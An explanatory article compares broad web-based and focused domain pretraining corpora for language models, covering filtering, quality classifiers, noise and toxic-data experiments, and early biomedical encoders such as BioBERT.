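# Broad and focused pretraining corpora for language models: noise, bias and specialisation

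## What are broad and focused training corpora?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely words are to appear beside or after other words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model learns its grammar and its medical or other knowledge from a large collection of text called the training corpus, so the choice of corpus is one of the main decisions a developer makes. A broad corpus draws on many subjects and sources, and is usually made up mostly of filtered web pages. A focused corpus comes from a single field, such as the abstracts of biomedical papers or the opinions of courts. Developers of medical, legal and financial models have chosen differently between the two, and they disagree about how each choice affects a model's skill, false answers and biases.

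### How a model learns from text

Before training begins, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The fixed list of tokens a model can use, its vocabulary, is also built from a corpus. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, until the list reaches a set length. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, says this length is typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in current models. Words that are frequent in the corpus become single tokens, while rare ones stay in fragments. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2021) shows this in BERT, a general model whose 30,000-token vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and books. The vocabulary includes "insulin", but "naloxone",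 the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, is split into na-lo-xon-e.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In its commonest form, next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the continuation. The training software then looks up the token that actually came and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and full certainty in the right token costs nothing. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, write the penalty for a whole document x as

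L(x; θ) = − Σₛ log p_θ(xₛ | x₍<ₛ₎)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and x₍<ₛ₎ for all the tokens before position s. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average loss, and lower is better. After each batch of text an optimiser shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If many pages repeat a falsehood, a high probability for that falsehood lowers the loss just as a high probability for a fact does.

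BERT is trained differently, as a masked language model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that such a model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. In the standard recipe, the software picks 15% of the tokens, replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. It then computes the loss on the picked tokens.

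A model trained this way is an encoder. It turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding text, and developers add a small classifier on top, which might mark the drug names in a sentence or sort abstracts by type of cancer research. Unlike encoders, generative models such as GPT-4 or Llama write answers, producing one token at a time and appending it to the text. Generative models can hallucinate, which means producing fluent statements that are false or unsupported, whereas an encoder's typical error is a wrong label. This difference matters when reading the older evidence, because the biomedical models that Gu and colleagues compared were encoders with about 100 million parameters, while the models people now consult for advice are generative and far larger.

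### What the two kinds of corpus contain

Most broad corpora begin with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit of the same name. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages, grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, and probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens. Developers filter it heavily before use. Dolma 3 Mix, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data along with the model.

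| Source | Kind of text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Science PDFs | Academic documents | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Stack-Edu | Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| FineMath | Web pages with mathematics | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| LaTeX preprints | Research papers | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopaedic text | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
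| Total | | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The web portion started as 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam and adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and anything a language detector did not classify as English, leaving about 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies brought that down to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated boilerplate brought it to 9.7 billion. The team chose the final proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes and predicting from their scores which mix would do best. As a result, it used its code collection about three times over and left out nearly half of the cleaned web text.

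Other recent open mixes contain at least as high a share of web data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that web data makes up 79.8% of the training data for SmolLM3 and 92.6% for Marin, both openly documented models.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and format, using small classifiers that imitate a large Llama model's judgements. Health made up 6.5% and science and technology 4.1%, compared with 8.1% for entertainment and 7.9% for politics. By format, personal blogs made up 22.9%, product pages 11.5% and academic writing 2.7%. Spam and advertising still accounted for 2.2% after cleaning. The health label also covers wellness and veterinary pages, so the share that resembles a medical journal is presumably well below 6.5%.

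Gu and colleagues assembled a very focused corpus for PubMedBERT, their biomedical encoder. It consists of 14 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, and contains 3.2 billion words (21 gigabytes). This was an ordinary size at the time, similar to the 3.3 billion words in BERT's general corpus. Dolma 3 Mix is over a thousand times as large as either.

A large corpus can also contain all of a small one. The training set of BloombergGPT, a financial model (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023), includes about 15 million PubMed abstracts, roughly equivalent to PubMedBERT's entire training corpus. These abstracts make up 0.5% of the training set's tokens.

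### A scale with two ends

Many specialised models lie between these extremes. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a study by the data company DatologyAI, measures the position with the mixture fraction δ, the share of pretraining tokens that comes from the domain dataset. PubMedBERT has a δ of 1, and a model pretrained only on general text has a δ of 0. BloombergGPT, with 51% financial text, has a δ of 0.51. The corpus of *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, is 73% general web text, 24% legal and legislative documents and 3% Wikipedia, so its δ for law is 0.24.

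A small domain dataset has to be repeated to reach a given δ. If pretraining runs for T tokens and the dataset holds D tokens, the model passes over the dataset E = Tδ/D times. In DatologyAI's main experiments, T was 200 billion and D was about 300 million, so a δ of 5% meant roughly 33 passes.

A δ of 0 for medicine means only that nobody added a medical dataset; the web crawl still contains health pages. δ also does not measure quality. About four fifths of BloombergGPT's financial tokens are web pages from sites that Bloomberg selected for financial relevance. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) labels 24 trillion tokens of web text by topic, format and quality, so that a developer can extract a medical or mathematical corpus with a simple database filter. "Focused" therefore describes the subject of a corpus, whether it consists of journal articles or of web pages about health.

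### Routes to a specialised model

Training from scratch starts with random parameters and, in its pure form, uses only domain text. The vocabulary also comes from the domain, so "naloxone" gets its own token. PubMedBERT was trained this way. The approach requires a great deal of domain text, and few fields have as much as biomedicine. PubMed has over thirty million abstracts and adds more than a million a year.

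Continued pretraining takes a finished general model and trains it further on domain text, using the same prediction task. BioBERT, an earlier biomedical encoder, is BERT with further training on PubMed. The developer does not have to repeat the general stage but inherits the general model's vocabulary, which splits some domain terms into fragments. The model may also lose general ability when training continues on narrow data, which is known as forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some general text back in. Many recent general models already have a specialised stage like this for mathematics or code, and Seto and colleagues put it at about 20% of training time.

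A developer can also mix the domain text into pretraining from the beginning. In DatologyAI's version, the developer repeats a small dataset 10 to 50 times among general web text, then trains on that dataset alone at the end.

Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that trains a pretrained model on a chosen task or dataset. Gu and colleagues used a training set with 5,203 marked examples to teach an encoder to find chemical names. Generative models are more often fine-tuned on questions paired with good answers. Researchers use the term loosely, however. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* uses "finetuning" to mean further training on raw domain text, which other researchers would call continued pretraining, so two papers on fine-tuning may be about different kinds of training.

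Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. A search system finds passages relevant to the user's question, such as clinical guidelines or statutes, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model can then use documents newer than its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The answer also depends on the search, so even a good model can answer wrongly if the search returns the wrong guideline. Retrieval can be used with a model produced by any of the other routes.

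### Noise and bias

People who call web text "noisy" may mean any of three things. One is that the text is irrelevant to the task. A page of football results can be written in faultless English and still be useless to a model that will label drug interactions. This kind of noise depends on the task, so the same page would be relevant for a sports newspaper.

A different problem is malformed or duplicated text, such as leftover menus, garbled characters, strings of search keywords and many copies of the same press release. In the pool for Dolma 3, 67% of the documents that had passed the first filters were exact duplicates. Curated sources need cleaning too, so Gu and colleagues dropped abstracts of fewer than 128 words. However, earlier research found that widely copied documents tend to be better, so Ettinger and colleagues removed the copies and then repeated the documents that scored highest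 for quality.

False text may be fluent, relevant and unique. A page that recommends a worthless cancer cure can pass every filter described so far, because those filters measure length, symbols, repetition and language. The quality score does not help much either, because it rates a page by its resemblance to sample texts, largely chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and does not check the page's claims against the facts. Developers can instead choose their sources. Wu and colleagues took BloombergGPT's news mostly from reputable outlets to keep it factual and less biased, but this aim does not show how much false text the choice kept out.

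"Bias" can refer to the corpus or to the model. A corpus is biased when it over-represents some people, places or subjects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) collects examples from C4, a widely used filtered crawl whose English part leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. C4's multilingual counterpart has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, and the text in languages with so little data is also noisier. Some of the imbalance arises before filtering. Paris (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, points out that no later step can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Some of it is deliberate, such as Dolma 3's English-only rule or a focused corpus's emphasis on its subject.

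A model is biased when its behaviour is skewed, for example when it rates the same job application lower under a different name, or assumes American law when the user has not mentioned a country. Barolo makes the usual claim that patterns over-represented in the training data become over-represented in the output. A skewed corpus is therefore a reason to expect skewed behaviour, but only testing the model's answers can establish it. Later training may also have weakened the skew or added to it.

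### The case for each side

The argument for focused corpora is that general text bears little resemblance to the text of a technical field. Gu and colleagues argue that learning carries over from one body of text to another when the target text is scarce and the source is similar to it. Biomedical text is plentiful and unlike general text, so training on general text may lower performance (negative transfer). A general vocabulary breaks technical terms into meaningless pieces, and the model uses capacity to reassemble them. Continued pretraining may not repair the damage, because the starting point of training influences the final model. Seto and colleagues add that a training step on one domain can adjust the parameters without compromising for other domains. Developers of a focused corpus can also know what it contains, date the documents, check their sources, and exclude blogs and advertisements.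 PubMedBERT, which was built on these principles, outscored encoders pretrained wholly or partly on general text on most of its developers' biomedical tests.

Advocates of breadth reply that much of what a specialist model needs is shared with other fields. Every domain uses the same syntax, and Seto and colleagues note that a training step on such common features benefits all domains at once. Broad corpora are now far larger than any focused one and already contain much of the specialist literature. They also contain the words that patients and small investors use, which journals and company filings mostly lack. Barolo credits diverse pretraining with models' ability to handle tasks they weren't trained for. Wu and colleagues expected the same diversity to help BloombergGPT with unfamiliar subjects, and the legal text and program code in its training data were useful to other teams at Bloomberg.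 General text also helps a model learn from a small domain dataset. In DatologyAI's experiments, models trained on domain text alone began to overfit after about five passes, meaning that their loss on unseen domain text rose again, but when general text was mixed in, the same dataset could be repeated dozens of times without overfitting.

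## Does irrelevant or low-quality text harm a model?

One argument for focused corpora is that irrelevant text may dilute what a model learns. If only 1% of a corpus's tokens concern medicine, a model trained on the whole corpus might learn medicine less well than one trained on that 1% alone. Whether this happens depends on how easily the model can recognise medical text from its context, and on whether it has enough parameters and training to also learn the rest of the corpus.

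### Telling domains apart

Suppose that a particular word follows a particular phrase with probability 0.5 in medical text and 0.01 elsewhere on the web, and that medical text makes up 1% of the corpus. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of text minimises its loss by predicting the average:

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149

With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is measured in bits. A model trained only on medical text would give the word its true probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Training on the mixed corpus lowers that probability to 0.0149 and raises the loss to about 6.1 bits, an increase of about 5.1 bits each time the word appears in medical text.

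Context removes most of this penalty. Suppose the passage also mentions a dose in milligrams, a cue that is 1,000 times more likely in medical text than elsewhere. Before the cue, the odds that the passage is medical are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 1,000, which gives 1,000 to 99, or a probability of 91%. The predicted probability becomes 0.91 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.01, or about 0.456, and the penalty falls to about 0.13 bits. A second, equally strong and independent cue would reduce it to about 0.0001 bits.

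The extra loss on a whole document is also limited. Because medical text makes up 1% of the mixture, an ideal model of the mixture assigns any medical document at least 1% of the probability that a purely medical model would. Its total loss on the document is therefore higher by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the document is. For a 300-token abstract, that is at most about 0.02 bits per token.

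This assumes that the model represents both kinds of text perfectly and weighs cues according to Bayes' rule. A small or briefly trained model may do neither. Even an ideal model needs cues to tell which kind of text it is reading, and short inputs may not contain any. For example, "MS" usually means multiple sclerosis in a neurology journal, but on the web it may also mean Microsoft, Mississippi or a manuscript. A full clinical letter has enough context to make the meaning clear, but a model given a two-word search query may choose a more common web meaning.

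### Competition for capacity

A model's parameters are finite, so text on one subject can crowd out another. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) proves this for a very simple network, a linear map whose rank limits how many independent patterns it can hold. If the map is given k tasks whose inputs never overlap, and its rank is at least k, it can fit every task as well as a separate map would. If the rank is too low to hold every pattern, the best map drops the weakest ones, and its error rises by the sum of their squared strengths. All else being equal, the weakest patterns belong to the tasks that are rarest in the training data, such as a subject that fills 1% of a corpus.

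Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the competition in language models. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They then turned these facts into short biographies using varied sentence templates. Because the facts are random, a model cannot guess them from general knowledge, and they can calculate how many bits it must have stored to predict them as well as it does. Each person's facts amount to about 48 bits, not counting the name.

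Models across a wide range of sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the estimated content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. A large model is therefore unlikely to run out of room for common facts, but facts that appear only rarely are a problem.

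To test the effect of junk, the researchers took one eighth of the training tokens from the useful biographies and seven eighths from the biographies of 100 million other people, a group so large that most of its members never appeared in training. The useful facts appeared as many times as before, so training took eight times as long.

| Other seven eighths of the tokens | Exposures of each useful fact | Useful facts stored, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
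|---|---|---|
| Random biographies | 100 | 20 times fewer |
| Random biographies | 300 | 3 times fewer |
| Random biographies | 600 | 1.5 times fewer |
| Random biographies | 1,000 | 1.3 times fewer |
| Biographies of the same 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | No change |
| Random biographies, with useful text marked | 100 | 2 times fewer |
| Random biographies, with useful text marked | 300 | No change |

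The row for 1,000 exposures understates the harm from junk. Without junk, 1,000 exposures would have doubled the amount stored, so the model trained with junk stored well under half of what a model trained on clean data would store after the same number of exposures.

The marker in the last two rows was a single special token at the start of each useful biography. It contained no information about the facts, and nobody labelled it as a sign of quality. But it was a cue, like the milligram dose in the calculation above, and the model learned that text after it was worth storing. Without the marker, useful and junk biographies shared the same templates and differed only in the names. A football report is much easier to distinguish from a drug trial, so the twentyfold loss is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ordinary web text. The row showing no harm also matters, because much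 of the web repeats the same popular facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each real document. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested this with full web addresses and found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched the nine-task average of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality produced no noticeable gain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), however, reports that machine-generated topics worked about as well as addresses, and *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality labels also speed up training if they are fine-grained enough. These experiments measured performance on general tasks, so they do not show whether rare medical facts benefit as much as the synthetic biographies did.

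Competition can also arise within a single field. PubMedBERT performed somewhat worse when Gu and colleagues added full-text biomedical articles to the abstracts it was trained on. Developers can also avoid some of the competition by splitting a general model into specialised ones during training, as Seto and colleagues did at Apple.

### Garbled text

Web crawls contain strings of nonsense from decoding errors and abandoned sites. To measure their effect, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText, a collection of 8 billion tokens. They mixed in random tokens, making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, then measured the loss on clean text. The loss rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Part of this small rise occurred because a model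 trained on 20% noise has a fifth fewer steps to learn from real text.

Their explanation resembles the cue calculation. The proof assumes that no passage could be both real text and noise, so a few tokens are enough to identify the noise. Random tokens are also almost impossible to learn, and the loss on them fell very slowly during training. The model therefore had little to gain by giving up accuracy on real text to predict them.

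Ru and colleagues also used the models' internal representations to classify texts in four datasets. A linear classifier averaged 71.2% with no noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. When the same amount of noise came from a narrow band of the vocabulary, the average fell to 69.8%, even though this model had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with noise from the whole vocabulary. This slight drop disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier.

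Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl: invented words made of random letters, and additional real web pages with their words shuffled. The shuffled pages amounted to as much as eight times the original data. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, got worse in every case. At 330 million parameters, models trained on most of the shuffled mixtures eventually overtook the model trained on the original pages alone. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can use this without learning to write in scrambled order.

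The advantage disappeared at the first token of a document, as the calculation would suggest, because the model has no context there to indicate whether the coming text is normal or shuffled. Unlike shuffled text, a false statement in a normal-looking page, such as fluent but wrong medical advice, may never be recognisable from its context. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn a falsehood that it reads often enough.

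### How a quality classifier works

Simple rules can catch garbled pages and repeated menus. To rank the pages that remain, developers usually train a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, describe the standard procedure:

1. The developer chooses a reference set of good documents, such as Wikipedia articles or well-rated answers to questions, and draws an equal number of random web pages for comparison.
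2. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in the Apple experiments) that summarises its content and style.
3. A logistic regression finds the weights for those numbers that best separate the two groups. For any new page it outputs a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to come from the reference set.
4. The developer scores a sample of the crawl to find the cut-off for the desired share, such as the top 10%.
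5. Software scores every page and discards those below the cut-off.

An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of such a page in the reference set and on the web. A type of page that is ten times commoner in the reference set scores 10/11, or 0.91. A type that is very common in both scores only 0.5. The filter therefore favours pages that are unusual for the web, as well as pages that resemble the references.

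Nait Saada and colleagues tested increasingly strict filters with models of 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but the models' loss on the reference set often fell at first and then rose again. With two reference sets, the strictest filters led to a higher loss than no filtering. The filter was removing typical web text more than it was finding text like the references. When the reference set consisted of mathematical web pages, too strict a cut-off also lowered accuracy on the science questions, probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

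The score can also depend on a document's style and format. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia and found that the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of them, letting in pages it had excluded. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes the opposite mistake. A classifier whose reference set was questions and answers gave well-written news articles scores near zero, apparently because they were not in question-and-answer form.

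### What filtering gains

It is hard to compare filters fairly when every team uses a different model. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) solved this by fixing the model, the training code and the number of training tokens, so that only the data could vary. They started with 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. They ran 416 experiments and scored most of them on Core, an average over 22 tasks in which 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect result.

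Models with 1.4 billion parameters had a Core score of 27.5 when their training data was cleaned only by rules. Also filtering for the pages with the most incoming links lowered the score to 26.1, while filtering for pages that a language model judged helpful raised it to 28.6. The best result, 30.2, came from fastText, a classifier that needs little compute and works from single words and word pairs. The reference set mattered even more than the type of classifier. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, fastText reached 35.7 with Wikipedia as its reference and 41.0 with chatbot-style instructions and popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered that 41.0 to 38.7.

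The team also tested the common practice of adding curated sources. When Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and Stack Exchange answers made up a third of the data, scores rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three weakly filtered crawls but fell by 1.2 points for the team's own filtered crawl, DCLM-Baseline. A reputable source therefore won't necessarily improve a general model whose web text is already good.

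*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings, applied it to all 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb corpus and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, called FineWeb-Edu. They trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one model on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu. The filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%, where guessing gives 25%. On ARC, it raised accuracy from 46% to 57%.

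Later datasets have outperformed both. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the same series, cites Nvidia's comparison of models with 8 billion parameters. Training on a trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu gave an average score of 53.2 on ten tasks, compared with 57.0 for DCLM-Baseline and 60.1 for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ. Nemotron-CC also contains rewritten web pages, which may help because a model learns a fact more reliably when it has seen it in several wordings. The gain over DCLM-Baseline may therefore come as much from rewriting as from filtering.

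Apple's *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced BETR, a method that makes the selection target explicit by ranking web pages by their similarity to benchmark training questions and keeping the best matches. Across more than 500 models, BETR reached a given score with less than half the compute that DCLM-Baseline needed and about a fifth of what unfiltered text needed. Selecting for a single benchmark produced specialist models with weaker general ability. Selecting for 39 varied benchmarks, none among the ten used for scoring, still matched or beat the older filters, which is some evidence that the method does more than fit models to the benchmarks that score them.

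Filters designed for a general model can discard text that a specialised model needs. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours pages on education and history and reduces the share of business, finance and law. Its instructions to Llama also favoured school-level knowledge, to keep research abstracts from dominating. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in rule-based cleaning. A rule requiring a minimum share of alphabetic characters, meant to catch garbled pages, also removed pages full of formulas. The standard rules kept 32.6% of the documents. Relaxing the rules and exempting mathematics, science and code raised this to 87.3%, and a classifier then filtered the remaining documents. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the resulting corpus scored 1.8% higher on average than those trained on the main alternatives. Filters also differ in whose writing they remove,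 which can affect a model's cultural biases.

### How strict should a filter be?

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that this repetition can make filtered data worse than unfiltered data. They trained CLIP models, which match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. A popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose captions fit best. After training on 128 million examples, which meant seeing each selected pair about ten times, models trained on the filtered data had 7.5% higher average accuracy on 18 tasks than models trained on the unfiltered pool. Beyond 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

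To explain this, they modelled the error after n examples as

y = a·nᵇ + d

where b is negative, and a more negative b means that the data reduce error faster. They assumed that b shrinks by half after every τ repetitions. Good data start with a strongly negative b, but repetition pushes it towards zero, and at some point a mediocre example that the model has never seen becomes more useful than an excellent one it has seen thirty times. The right filter therefore depends on how much training the developer can afford.

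Image–text models learn by comparing examples with one another, so these figures may not apply to language models, though the pattern seems to. In Apple's experiments with BETR, the best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of training compute), and the estimated best share at 10²³ FLOPs was about 30%. *InfoLaw* (2026) includes the falling value of repeated text in a scaling law for language models. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) trained models of 100 million parameters on a mix of scarce high-quality text and unlimited web text. When the best slice held only 26 million tokens, loosening the filter worked better than repeating that slice. As the pool grew, strict selection began to work better. Many specialist corpora are closer to the small end of this range.

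Mohri and colleagues compared five filters with no filtering on a sample of 670 million Common Crawl tokens, training models for many passes over each version. With 330 million parameters or more, and enough training, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss on clean English text, even though 72% of it had failed the English-language filter. It never gave the lowest loss for the smallest models. The strictest filter, however, left only about 14 million tokens, so its models were trained on the same small corpus many times. The result shows only that discarded text has some value when a developer has run out of better text.

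The same paper estimates that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool would need about 10³⁰ FLOPs to outperform rule-based cleaning. That is roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run the researchers cite, so filtering is still worthwhile for any run that is now feasible. They expect it to stay important while compute is scarce.

### Can toxic text be useful?

Many developers remove abusive text from the corpus so that the model will not produce it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying it.

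In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how toxic pretraining data affects a model once later training and other controls are applied. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, the filtered crawl, and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up 0% to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance. They then gave the models prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups, and from Real Toxicity Prompts, and scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 100.

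| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
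| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Steering, the most effective method, finds the direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from toxicity as the model generates text. Li and colleagues argue that a model needs examples of toxicity to represent it separately from unrelated concepts. If the representations overlap, suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data than from that of a model trained without it.

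Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan data and rose above that. Preference training is the more persuasive case, because it cut toxicity sharply while barely changing the loss of either model. The experiment used small models and one exceptionally abusive source, so it doesn't establish 10% as the right share for a large model. It does show that judging a corpus by the model before steering or preference training can be misleading, at least when the model can later be trained to recognise and suppress that kind of text.

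### What general text gives a specialist

Off-topic text may even help a model, most obviously by supplying the everyday language that journals mostly lack. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, the model trained on the broader corpus was better at predicting Reddit posts and tweets, while the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. FineWeb-Edu's strengths may be what a model used only on papers needs, but patients' writing is closer to Reddit posts and tweets.

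General text also contains everyday knowledge that specialist writers take for granted, such as that a patient who lives alone may have nobody to collect a prescription. Filtering for educational value can weaken this kind of knowledge. The FineWeb team chose a minimum rating of 3 partly to protect performance on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. But the differences reported in *The Magic Correlations* (2026) are less than a point, which is weak grounds for choosing a corpus. Models with a billion parameters averaged 51.2% on commonsense tasks after training on a general crawl and 50.8% after training on FineWeb-Edu. On science tasks, they averaged 54.3% and 55.1% respectively.

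The evidence on reasoning is more indirect. In Li and colleagues' DataComp-LM experiments, selecting pages that resembled instructions and plain-language explanations worked much better than selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia. One plausible reason is that explanations show how a conclusion follows from a question. A medical model may be able to reuse that pattern even when it comes from pages about engines or tax. The experiments did not separate this effect from other differences between the two sets of pages, so the explanation remains a guess. A developer who wants such patterns in a specialist model can select pages that contain them and leave out other unrelated text, such as football results.

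## What did BioBERT, SciBERT and PubMedBERT show?

Biomedicine was the first field where researchers had a good chance to compare focused and broad pretraining, because it had a vast literature to train on and many small datasets for testing software that reads it. Between 2019 and 2021, three teams trained encoders with the same design as BERT-Base, the smaller version of BERT. BioBERT continued training from BERT, while SciBERT and PubMedBERT started from scratch on different collections of papers. Because the models are otherwise so similar, their scores reflect the training text more directly than a comparison of today's chatbots would.

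### BioBERT: continuing from a general model

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) built BioBERT by continuing BERT's masked-word training on 4.5 billion words of PubMed abstracts. Some versions also used 13.5 billion words of full-text articles from the archive PubMed Central. Version 1.1, which later comparisons generally use, was trained only on the abstracts, which took 23 days on eight graphics processors. The team kept BERT's vocabulary so that BioBERT could reuse BERT's parameters and replace BERT in existing software. With this vocabulary, BioBERT splits "immunoglobulin" into seven pieces.

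They fine-tuned the model for three kinds of task. In named entity recognition, it marks every disease, drug, gene or species in a text. In relation extraction, it decides whether a sentence links two entities, such as a gene and a disease. In question answering, it finds the answer in a passage. The usual score for the first two is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the right answers that it finds):

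F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect model scores 100.

According to the paper's abstract, BioBERT beat the best earlier systems by 0.62 points in entity recognition, 2.80 in relation extraction and 12.24 in question answering. Those systems had various other designs, so these gains do not measure the effect of biomedical text. The right comparison for that is with plain BERT, which scored 2.01 points below the best earlier systems in entity recognition. BioBERT 1.1 therefore beat BERT by 2.63 points on that task, and it was ahead on all nine datasets, by between 0.6 and 4.7 points.

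In question answering, plain BERT beat the earlier systems by 7.0 points, and biomedical training added another 5.24. These scores are mean reciprocal rank, which awards 1 if the right answer is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. When asked which bacterium causes the skin infection erythrasma, BERT marked only "Corynebacterium", while BioBERT marked the full name, "Corynebacterium minutissimum". Results were less consistent in relation extraction, where BioBERT 1.1 gained 2.7 points on interactions between chemicals and proteins and 0.5 on one gene–disease dataset, but lost 4.9 on another, which contains only 355 relations.

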